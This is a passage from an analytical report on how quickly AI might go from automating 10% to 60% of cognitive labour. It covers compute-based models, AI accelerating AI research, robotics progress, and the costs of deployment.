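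The original model predicted AI that could do all cognitive tasks by about 2040. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028.

The first change has much better support than the second. The 2.5% estimate is based on tests in which AI matched people on programming and research tasks lasting half an hour to a few hours, and on interviews with researchers about what AI might automate. Neither source measures a share of tasks. The update gives 1% to 10% as a reasonable range.

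An error in this starting share would mostly shift the dates, with little effect on the time from 10% to 60%. On Davidson's straight line, going from 2.5% to 10% takes 0.8 orders of magnitude. If AI could already do 10% of research tasks in late 2024, it would reach every later level about nine months earlier, not counting any extra help it gave to research.

In the update's central scenario, AI can do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. A straight line between the last two points reaches 60% in March 2028, so the interval from 10% to 60% is 2.2 years. This is shorter than 2.8 years partly because AI speeds up its own development near the end. The 2.2 years also cover only AI research tasks, which the update forecast AI would master a year or two before the rest of the economy's work.

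The evidence from late 2026 is compatible with a figure around 20% but doesn't establish it. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which on its own would suggest that AI is ahead of the central scenario. In Epoch AI's October test, a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work, which suggests that AI is behind that scenario. Davidson's definition falls somewhere between these standards because it requires AI to work alone but gives firms a year to adapt. Neither test allowed for that adaptation.

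The evidence counts more clearly against the update's fast scenario, in which AI could do 10% of research tasks in 2024, more than a third in 2025 and all of them by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, AI still can't do all of them. The slow scenario, in which AI can do all of them around 2036, remains possible, but it assumes that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, half the rate in recent estimates.

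In the update's central scenario, growth also slows as training gets more expensive. By the early 2030s, computation grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.25-fold, a combined 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Going from 10% to 60% entirely at that rate would take about four years if AI's own research did not speed it up.

### Whether compute is enough

A new method can raise AI's abilities without a larger training run. The reviewer of Davidson's study gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reviewer thought another such idea might bring full automation within a few years. Such methods count as efficiency gains in effective compute, but the reviewer considered chain-of-thought prompting a change in kind that no one could have predicted from past measurements of efficiency. Davidson gave about a 6% chance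 to a sudden jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

*GATE* deals with part of this problem by counting the computing that AI uses while it works:

capability = training compute × (extra computing per task)^(1/m)

Here m is the number of orders of magnitude of extra computation on a task that can replace one order of magnitude in training. Epoch AI puts it between one and two. If m is two, letting a model use 100 times as much computation on a task is worth a training run ten times larger. If developers could do this throughout, AI would reach 10% and 60% earlier by the same amount of time, so the interval wouldn't change. If they discovered it between the two dates, they would save one of the three orders of magnitude, and with twelvefold annual growth the interval would fall from 2.8 years to 1.9. Epoch AI expects such gains to run out after a few orders of magnitude, because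 a model that is too weak for a task can't make up for it by thinking longer.

The reviewer also doubted that better algorithms multiply the effect of hardware by the same factor at every scale. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, had an advantage over an older type of language model that grew with scale. In one comparison, a tenfold increase in computation improved a transformer as much as about a fifteenfold increase improved the older design. Between 10^24 and 10^36 operations, the newer design's advantage would then grow about 150-fold instead of staying constant. Another change of that kind, before AI reaches 10%, would shorten the interval at twelvefold growth from 2.8 years to about 2.6. It could shift the dates much more, because the distance from today's AI to full automation is longer than the distance from 10% to 60%.

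Data is a bigger omission, and the models have no good way to account for it. More chips don't help much without suitable training data. Developers can generate large numbers of programming exercises, but few records exist of how a site manager decides which delay to worry about. AI-written text may also lower the quality of the data developers collect from the web.

Davidson accepts that a shortage of data could slow progress, and suggests that a fuller model would measure a combined gap, which developers could cross with either more computing power or better data. Higher spending should help with both, but Davidson concedes that good data, unlike computing power, wasn't already doubling every one to three years. Davidson made the final estimates about 30% longer than the model's, partly for this reason and partly because organisations take time to put AI and people to new uses.

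How a data shortage affects the 10-to-60 interval depends on which tasks lack data. If useful data is scarce for all kinds of work, AI reaches 10% later too, and the interval may not change much. If developers have plenty of data for the first 10% of tasks but little for the next 50%, nearly all of the delay falls within the interval. The second case seems more likely to me, because developers tend to start with work that already has good records and answers they can check.

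The tests in earlier sections offer a rough check on Davidson's distance of about three orders of magnitude of effective compute. The Remote Labor Index implies that AI will take ten to fifteen months to go from 10% to 60% of freelance projects, or 0.9 to 1.35 orders of magnitude if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The MIT survey of written tasks implies 6.2 years, or 6.7 orders of magnitude. Davidson's figure falls between the two, but so would almost any figure in the range that Davidson considers plausible. The index probably understates the distance, because better agent software produced some of the gains, and the survey probably overstates it, because its models couldn't use software or revise their answers.

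## How AI that speeds up AI research shortens the interval

Using Davidson's estimates of the effective compute required, AI would go from being able to automate 10% of cognitive tasks to 60% in about 2.8 years if effective compute grew twelvefold every year. But growth won't stay constant if AI does part of the research that improves AI. In Davidson's main simulation, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years without AI's help with research and about five years with it. That help shortens the interval from 10% to 60% by a smaller proportion, because AI speeds up research most as it nears 100%.

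### The loop and its limits

Suppose AI takes over a fifth of a laboratory's research tasks, such as setting up experiments and fixing code. The researchers spend the freed time on the other four-fifths, so the laboratory gets at least 25% more research done with the same staff. It finds better algorithms sooner, and the next model can take over more of the research.

AI that can do more work also speeds up AI research by earning more revenue, which companies spend on chips and researchers. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Human effort on algorithms then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and effort on chip design by 17% instead of 4%. This happens before AI reaches 10%, so investment is already rising when the interval starts.

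Growth economists usually describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is the amount of research done each year and θ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If research grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Davidson's estimates imply that λ/β is about 1.25 for algorithms, so research growing by 25% a year eventually makes them 31% more efficient each year. For chips, λ/β is about 5.

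Because research has diminishing returns, AI has to keep boosting research to keep progress fast. If AI doubled the amount of research once, with no further boost, the rate of progress would double at first and then slowly return to its old level. The lasting gain would be a lead of 2.8 years, the time research would have taken to double anyway at 25% a year.

If AI did all the research, better algorithms could let the same chips run more AI researchers, and R would grow in proportion to A. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, which gives Davidson's ratio of 1.25, each doubling of A would take 13% less time than the one before. But experiments also need chips. If researchers' labour and chips for experiments matter equally, and the number of chips is fixed, λ for labour falls to 0.5. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the one before, so the speed-up fades unless companies add chips.

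### What Davidson's simulations found

The table sets Davidson's simulated results beside Davidson's personal estimates:

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Davidson's own view, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Simulated, AI research tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, AI research tasks | 1 | 5 | 25 |

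The simulated figures include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Davidson's own range is wider because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in training and using AI.

The simulated median is shorter than the five years in the main simulation for two reasons. The simulations have a smaller median effective compute gap, which reduces the figure to about four years. They also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which reduces it to about three.

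Most of the time saved comes from AI automating part of the research. If automating a share x of research speeds up progress by 1/(1−x), the lowest figure in Davidson's formula, going from 20% to 100% takes two-fifths as long as it would without AI's help, which is almost exactly the reduction from 12 years to five. The same formula shortens the time from 10% to 60% by only about a third. In the run that takes 12 years without AI's help, this would cut the time from about nine years to six.

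The second half of the interval also gets shorter than the first. If the share of labour AI can automate rose by ten percentage points a year without AI's help in research, each half would take 2.5 years. With that help, the rise from 10% to 35% would take 1.9 years and the rise from 35% to 60% would take 1.3.

### Why it matters that research comes first

AI may automate its own development before it automates most other work. Davidson gives the example of AI that can do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI development suits persistent trial and error, which current AI does well. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes models better, and they can test that without explaining why the method works.

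If the odds for research are always as far ahead as in Davidson's example, AI can do 23% of research tasks when it can do 10% of the economy's, and 80% when it can do 60%. The wider interval then begins with research already moving faster. The table applies this to the 2.8-year estimate:

| What AI speeds up | AI automates research and other work together | AI automates research first |
|---|---|---|
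| Nothing | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Algorithms, chips and spending | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |

The middle row is the most realistic for an interval this short, because new chip factories take years to build. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns, which would lengthen the interval. It also assumes that AI does its share of research only as fast as people did. Companies could run far more AI researchers than they could hire human ones, which would shorten the interval.

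### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could replace all of a company's programmers, a milestone called the Automated Coder, whereas Davidson starts from a guess about effective compute.

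The next stage depends on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once a company runs short of chips for experiments, faster coding helps less and less, so the company has to learn more from each experiment. The last stage starts when AI can replace all the human researchers. Progress can then accelerate without more chips if AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it doesn't, the acceleration can fade.

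The model's forecast for full automation of coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder, was three to five years later than in the group's earlier model, mainly because it included a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% to account for factors outside the model, including AI's help with chip design and production. The model has no milestone at 60% of labour, but superintelligent AI could do far more than 60% of cognitive tasks, so these estimates suggest how quickly the later part of the interval might pass.

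The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It tracks the speed-up minus one, so going from 1.5 times to twice as fast counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1.

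The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of a new measurement of the early speed-up, after lowering their estimate of it the previous December.

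### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The measurement came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

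METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. If that held throughout the interval and applied to all leading companies, the 2.8 years would shrink to about 1.7. If progress were instead 1.4 times as fast, the lower figure, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the interval would be 2.1 years.

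Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change is much stronger when unreleased models are included.

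Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

- Training compute is still growing at its usual rate, so algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
- If chips for experiments matter as much as labour, researchers have to work about four to nine times as fast.
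- Months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. But in Davidson's formula, research labour increases tenfold only if AI does at least 54% of the tasks. Patel cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" just over 26% of the company's AI research and development, as of August. Even at the formula's upper limit, 26% would make labour only 2.5 times as productive. Claude's share may have risen a lot by October, and AI also speeds up work that people lead. If these don't explain the gap, either the tenfold figure is too high or the formula understates what AI adds.

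The 26% is up from less than 1% in February. At that rate, measured in log-odds, going from 10% to 60% would take less than four and a half months. The figure describes what one company had its AI do, so some of the rise comes from the company starting to use abilities the AI already had. Even so, the rise supports the idea that AI research is being automated far faster than other work.

Anthropic's public and private statements also differed slightly. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two in its public August report, but in the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

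METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that does not rely on company data. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, so this is the gain from using a model less than six months newer. The task also had a clear score, and AI tends to do best on tasks of that kind.

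OpenAI has mostly published figures on how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 days' work for every day a person worked, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures like these. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

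### Why the loop might stall

The main disagreement is over whether progress can keep accelerating when chips and data are limited. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI can achieve many orders of magnitude of improvement with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data.

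A shortage of chips for experiments would limit the gain but not eliminate it. If labour and chips matter equally, ten times the labour with the same chips gives about 3.2 times the research. Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Better research taste would also get more out of each experiment. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but this finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

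In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers the objection about data by arguing that AI can help produce it. Patel and a Princeton student compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The improvements in data came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers do without being experts in other fields. This answers the objection well for general training, but less well for work that leaves few written records.

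Steps in AI research that AI can't do may also hold back the rest of the research. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's account of a discussion that Patel hosted in September, gives three AI researchers' views. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected deciding what people actually want from AI to be the last job left to humans. Beren Millidge argued that AI would have to set goals, judge the results and set new goals for long periods without going off course. Charlie O'Neill doubted that current AI could invent the methods it might need to get much smarter.

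But all three still found it credible that researchers would become ten times as productive within two years. Both views can be right under the formula, because if people still had to do a tenth of the research, AI could make it ten times as fast by freeing them from the rest. Unautomated steps are a better argument against runaway growth after AI can automate 60% of labour than against a shorter interval between 10% and 60%.

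Slower growth in computing power is harder to dismiss. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms improved threefold a year, AI would take 6.4 years to go from automating 10% of labour to automating 60%. If AI made algorithms improve three times as fast, it would take 2.1 years. But that pace would be hard to sustain if there were also no new chips for experiments.

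Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in July they revised that figure to roughly 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's boost to AI research has grown very recently, or faster research hasn't yet produced equally fast gains in what AI can do.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If AI could automate 10% of cognitive tasks in 2026 and 100% in 2040, and covered Davidson's distances between automation levels at a steady pace, going from 10% to 60% would take about eight and a half years. It would take longer if most of the acceleration came near the end. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. If it is, most of the remaining interval would probably pass within a few years.

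## Physical work and the limit of what software alone can do

AI that speeds up its own development might master most computer work within a few years, but most jobs need somebody to be there in person. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs pay 46% of all wages. AI that could do all of these jobs and nothing else would be 23 percentage points short of 60% of jobs, or 14 points short of 60% of wages. The rest would have to come from the thinking parts of in-person jobs or from robots. If it has to come from robots, going from 10% to 60% could take about as long as robots lag behind software.

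### Which jobs people can do from home

In the first months of the Covid pandemic, Dingel and Neiman set out to estimate how much of the economy could carry on while people stayed at home. They used two O\*NET surveys, in which about 25 workers in a typical occupation describe their job. An occupation counted as impossible to do from home if it met any one of 15 conditions, for example if workers walk or run most of the time, if handling objects is very important, or if they use email less than once a month. By this test, all computing jobs and nearly all legal ones could be done from home, but only 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners could, and no building, cooking or cleaning jobs.

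The rules misclassify some jobs. They count childcare workers and kindergarten teachers as able to work from home, but not travel agents. If no teachers could work from home, the remote share of jobs would drop from 37% to about 31%. Another 14% of jobs fail only one condition, usually because they involve dealing directly with the public, which AI can sometimes do by phone or chat. Counting all of those jobs as remote would raise the total to 51% of jobs and 58% of wages, so software alone would still fall short of 60% whichever single condition was dropped.

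How much labour software alone could automate varies by place. In San Jose, jobs that can be done from home account for 66% of wages, so AI could pass 60% there without robots. In Fort Myers, Florida, they account for 34%. People in Mexico and Turkey could do fewer than a quarter of jobs from home, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the UK.

Those national figures assume that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, so they probably overstate the share of jobs that can be done remotely in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman cite a study by Saltiel that used surveys of workers in ten lower-income economies and found shares from 5% to 23%. Ghana's was roughly 5%, while Dingel and Neiman's method gives 14%. If the lower figure is right, AI that could do every remote job in Ghana would still fall short of the 10% threshold.

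Poorer countries may also automate physical work later. Garg and colleagues find that physical machinery is the main way to automate about 25% of exposed tasks in high-income countries, but only about 5% in low-income ones. The interval would therefore probably be longer for the whole world than for the United States.

### The thinking parts of physical jobs

The 37% figure covers only whole jobs that can be done remotely, so it leaves out the hours a nurse spends on notes or a pipe fitter spends on invoices. McKinsey's estimate that 65% of US working hours need no physical capabilities includes those hours. If remote jobs involve no physical work and all jobs have the same hours, non-physical work in in-person jobs accounts for 28 of those 65 percentage points, or 44% of the hours in those jobs. Software alone could then automate 60% of working hours, but only if it did all the work in remote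 jobs and 82% of the non-physical work in in-person jobs.

Some of this work is easy to separate from physical tasks. A hospital could have AI write discharge notes while nurses look after patients. But a lorry driver decides when to brake while driving, and AI that made that decision without working the pedals would save no hours. So the 65% is better read as an upper limit on what software can do. The 37% is too low as a limit on hours, because it leaves out work like the nurse's notes.

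### A fast rise, a plateau and a second rise

If robots lag well behind software, the share of labour that AI can automate rises quickly, flattens out as AI runs out of remote work, and rises again once robots improve. For example, suppose AI's share of remote work and its share of in-person work each follow a logistic curve with a growth rate of k = 1, and the second curve runs d years behind the first. Measured by wages, the total is

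share(t) = 0.46 / (1 + e^(−t)) + 0.54 / (1 + e^(−(t − d)))

where t is the number of years since AI could do half of remote work. With a delay of ten years, the share goes from 10% to 40% in 3.2 years. It then takes 5.6 years to go from 40% to 50%, and another year and a half to reach 60%. The whole interval is 10.2 years, although either kind of work would take only 2.6 years on its own.

AI would take seven years to reach 60%, but a forecaster who fitted one logistic curve to the rise from 10% to 40% would expect it to take less than a year and a half.

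The table shows the interval for other delays. The last column assumes that software can do the non-physical parts of every job, using McKinsey's 65%.

| Delay between software and robots | Remote jobs only, by number of jobs (37%) | Remote jobs only, by wages (46%) | All non-physical work, by hours (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
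| 5 years | 5.5 years | 5.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 years | 10.4 years | 10.2 years | 4.2 years |

A two-year delay hardly matters. With a ten-year delay, the interval is more than twice as long if AI can do only remote jobs as it is if AI can also do the non-physical parts of in-person jobs. With a delay that long, how well software can do those parts matters more than how fast it improves at office work.

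### Why robots may improve more slowly

Developers trained language models on text that people had already written. No comparable record exists of how hands move and how hard they press, so developers have to collect this data in real time from robots, or from people guiding them. Simulation helps. Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon builds simulated copies of real scenes and runs thousands of practice attempts in them, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). But simulations have to model friction, weight and soft materials accurately, or a robot will learn habits that fail on real objects.

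Physical mistakes also do more harm, because a person can delete a bad draft but can't undo a broken plate or a crushed finger. A robot that works near people has to notice them and change its movements in time, which many office tasks don't require.

Robots' dexterity is uneven in ways that are hard to predict. A person who can do one of two similar tasks can nearly always do the other, but a robot may be much worse at one of them. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time, and it tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts.

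A company can copy software in seconds, but it has to build each robot. Existing robots can use new software to do a job only if their hands and sensors are good enough for it.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Google DeepMind's next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026. It turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西 reports that, compared with an earlier baseline, its success rate rose from 5% to 100% at picking up pastries with tongs, from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, and from 0% to 40% at folding trousers. A new safety method that adjusts movements as the robot works made it 43% better at finishing tasks safely near people.

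The model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial, in which Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets from bins and put them in the right containers, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved performance, and that little of the improvement was lost when the robot moved to the real lines.

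The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind didn't publish the number of attempts, how long each took or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the robot could replace a worker. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket and errors are independent, a container of ten brackets would have no errors only two-thirds of the time. Going from 96% to 99.9% is a larger increase on the log-odds scale than going from 10% to 60%.

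The best evidence on unfamiliar settings comes from a simulation. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

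OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk to a goal without knocking anything over. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

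These tasks are tiny compared with the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Putting one dish in a rack takes a person a few seconds, and a kitchen porter does it hundreds of times in a shift, as well as scrubbing pans and mopping up. A 61% success rate on the robot test is therefore very weak evidence of the share of physical work that AI can automate.

Another simulated test, RoboColiseum, also suggests that language models are better at the reasoning involved in physical work than at the movements. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one case, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it without trouble once the researchers told it to use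 the handles. Blurred or partly blocked camera images lowered every model's score, which could be a problem in greasy kitchens and on dusty building sites.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the physical task with the longest record of serious attempts at automation. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless car that could complete a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entry covered a little over seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a paid service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody at the wheel, in October 2020, 15 years after the successful desert race.

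Waymo gave about 14 million rides in a handful of American cities in 2025. This was a large business for a robot company, but Uber arranged roughly a thousand times as many trips and deliveries that year.

Developers spent most of those 15 years teaching cars to handle rare events. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a car that drives perfectly in ordinary conditions may still be far too dangerous. Mistakes matter less in many other physical tasks. A hotel can accept a robot that drops one towel in a hundred, for example. Developers in 2005 also had much weaker AI than developers have now, so 15 years is probably too long an estimate for most robots.

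In other ways, though, driving was relatively easy to automate. Cars already existed in large numbers, roads have written rules and painted lines, and a car's computer mainly has to steer and control its speed. Care work has none of these advantages.

Driving also covers only a small part of what's missing. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, operating vehicles or other equipment is very important in occupations that account for about 6% of US jobs. If AI could do all of those jobs in addition to the remote ones, it would cover 43% of jobs, or 52% of wages.

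### Whether AI progress will carry over to robots

The case for a short delay has strengthened since the summer of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one index. The best system's odds of outscoring π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. The two best systems are now general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of every model built specially for robots.

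On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026. It then rose to 43% in three months. On the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, the best language model currently finishes one in ten. Playground projects that it would finish about nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the older pace. In log-odds, these figures imply the following times to go from 10% to 60%:

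| | At the older pace | At the pace since September |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed at least 80% of the time, five tests | 5.3 years | 10 months |
| Hardest tasks with real robots | 2.4 years | 7 months |

The faster figures are about as short as those from the Remote Labor Index. They depend heavily on two models released eight days apart. Playground finds that models built specially for robots are still improving at the older pace.

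Robots could plausibly keep up with software. Language models control robots by writing code, so better programmers should make better robot controllers. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between scores on coding tests and ratings on the robot index. If this correlation continues to hold, the same progress that automates office work will also improve robots, without the need for millions of hours of recordings of people doing physical tasks.

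But the newest leaders do much better with robots than their coding scores predict, and general intelligence doesn't explain the difference either. Playground believes that companies have begun training their models specifically to control robots, though its public results can't confirm this. Google's models show that better coding isn't enough. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, and the robot rating rose by 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, coding rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317. If Playground is right, progress carries over to robots when companies pay for the training. Robots could then keep improving as long as that training keeps working, but some of the recent jump may be a gain that companies can make only once.

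Speed and cost are also obstacles. Each success on the hardest real-robot tasks takes the best language model about half an hour and $115 of computing. Playground projects that both will fall as models fail less often, to about three minutes and $12 in a year if the recent pace continues. Until then, a robot that can do a task this way will often be useless to an employer.

The evidence fits a delay of a couple of years for sorting, packing and similar work in places that a company controls. In homes, hospitals and building sites, robots constantly encounter new objects and can hurt people, so five to ten years is more plausible given the history of automated driving. Those delays would make the interval in the example three to ten years, depending on where the missing 14 to 23 points come from.

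Building the robots could add to this. Davidson's definition requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does a task, and the natural equivalent for physical work is enough robots. The United States has about 160 million jobs, and 23% of that is about 37 million. If each robot could do the work of two people by running longer hours, replacing those workers would take more than 18 million robots.

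The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. Most were factory arms that couldn't clean a hotel room. Building 18 million robots would take 34 years at that rate, or about seven if output grew by 50% a year, and the United States would have to buy every robot made in that time.

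## Running costs and chip supply

Software spreads faster than robots, but every copy needs chips, and an employer gains nothing from AI that costs more than the worker. Davidson's definition of "readily automate" accounts for both problems. They lengthen the interval between 10% and 60% only if they delay the later tasks more than the early ones. At recent prices, the cost of running AI would probably add no more than a year or two, but a chip shortage could matter more if AI's abilities grow very quickly.

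### When automating a task pays

Automating a task saves an employer money if

adapting cost + hours × (running cost + checking cost) < hours × wage

The adapting cost is what the employer spends each year to fit the AI to its work and maintain it. Hours are the number of hours people now spend on the task each year, and the other costs are for each of those hours.

Suppose a firm pays a clerk $30 an hour to process invoices. AI could do an hour's worth of this work for $2, and checking the results would cost $8 in staff time, so the firm would save $20 an hour. If adapting the AI costs $20,000 a year, the firm needs at least 1,000 hours of invoices a year to break even, or about half a full-time job. A shop with 250 hours of invoices would lose money unless the cost of adapting the AI fell to $5,000. It wouldn't help the shop much if the AI cost nothing to run, since the saving would rise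 only to $22 an hour.

AI could therefore do a task well enough for any employer but be worth using only at large ones. Software companies can get around this by adapting the AI once and selling it to thousands of small firms.

### Computer vision in 2024

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to computer vision, AI that interprets images. They found 414 visual tasks in US businesses outside farming, such as inspecting products for damage. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a replacement would have to be, then estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years.

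One example in the study is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year in wages. The study's standard engineering costs are $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Counting employee benefits as well as wages, a firm would need about 150 bakers to recover those costs, even with free training data. Running the system would cost the five-baker shop at most $240 a year.

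At the costs of the time, only 23% of visual tasks, measured by pay, were worth automating. Visual tasks account for 1.6% of all pay, so this was about 0.4% of the total. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share of visual tasks worth automating rose to 49%. The standard engineering costs come from a single project that didn't involve images, but the result doesn't depend heavily on them, since cutting them by four-fifths raised the share to 33% at most.

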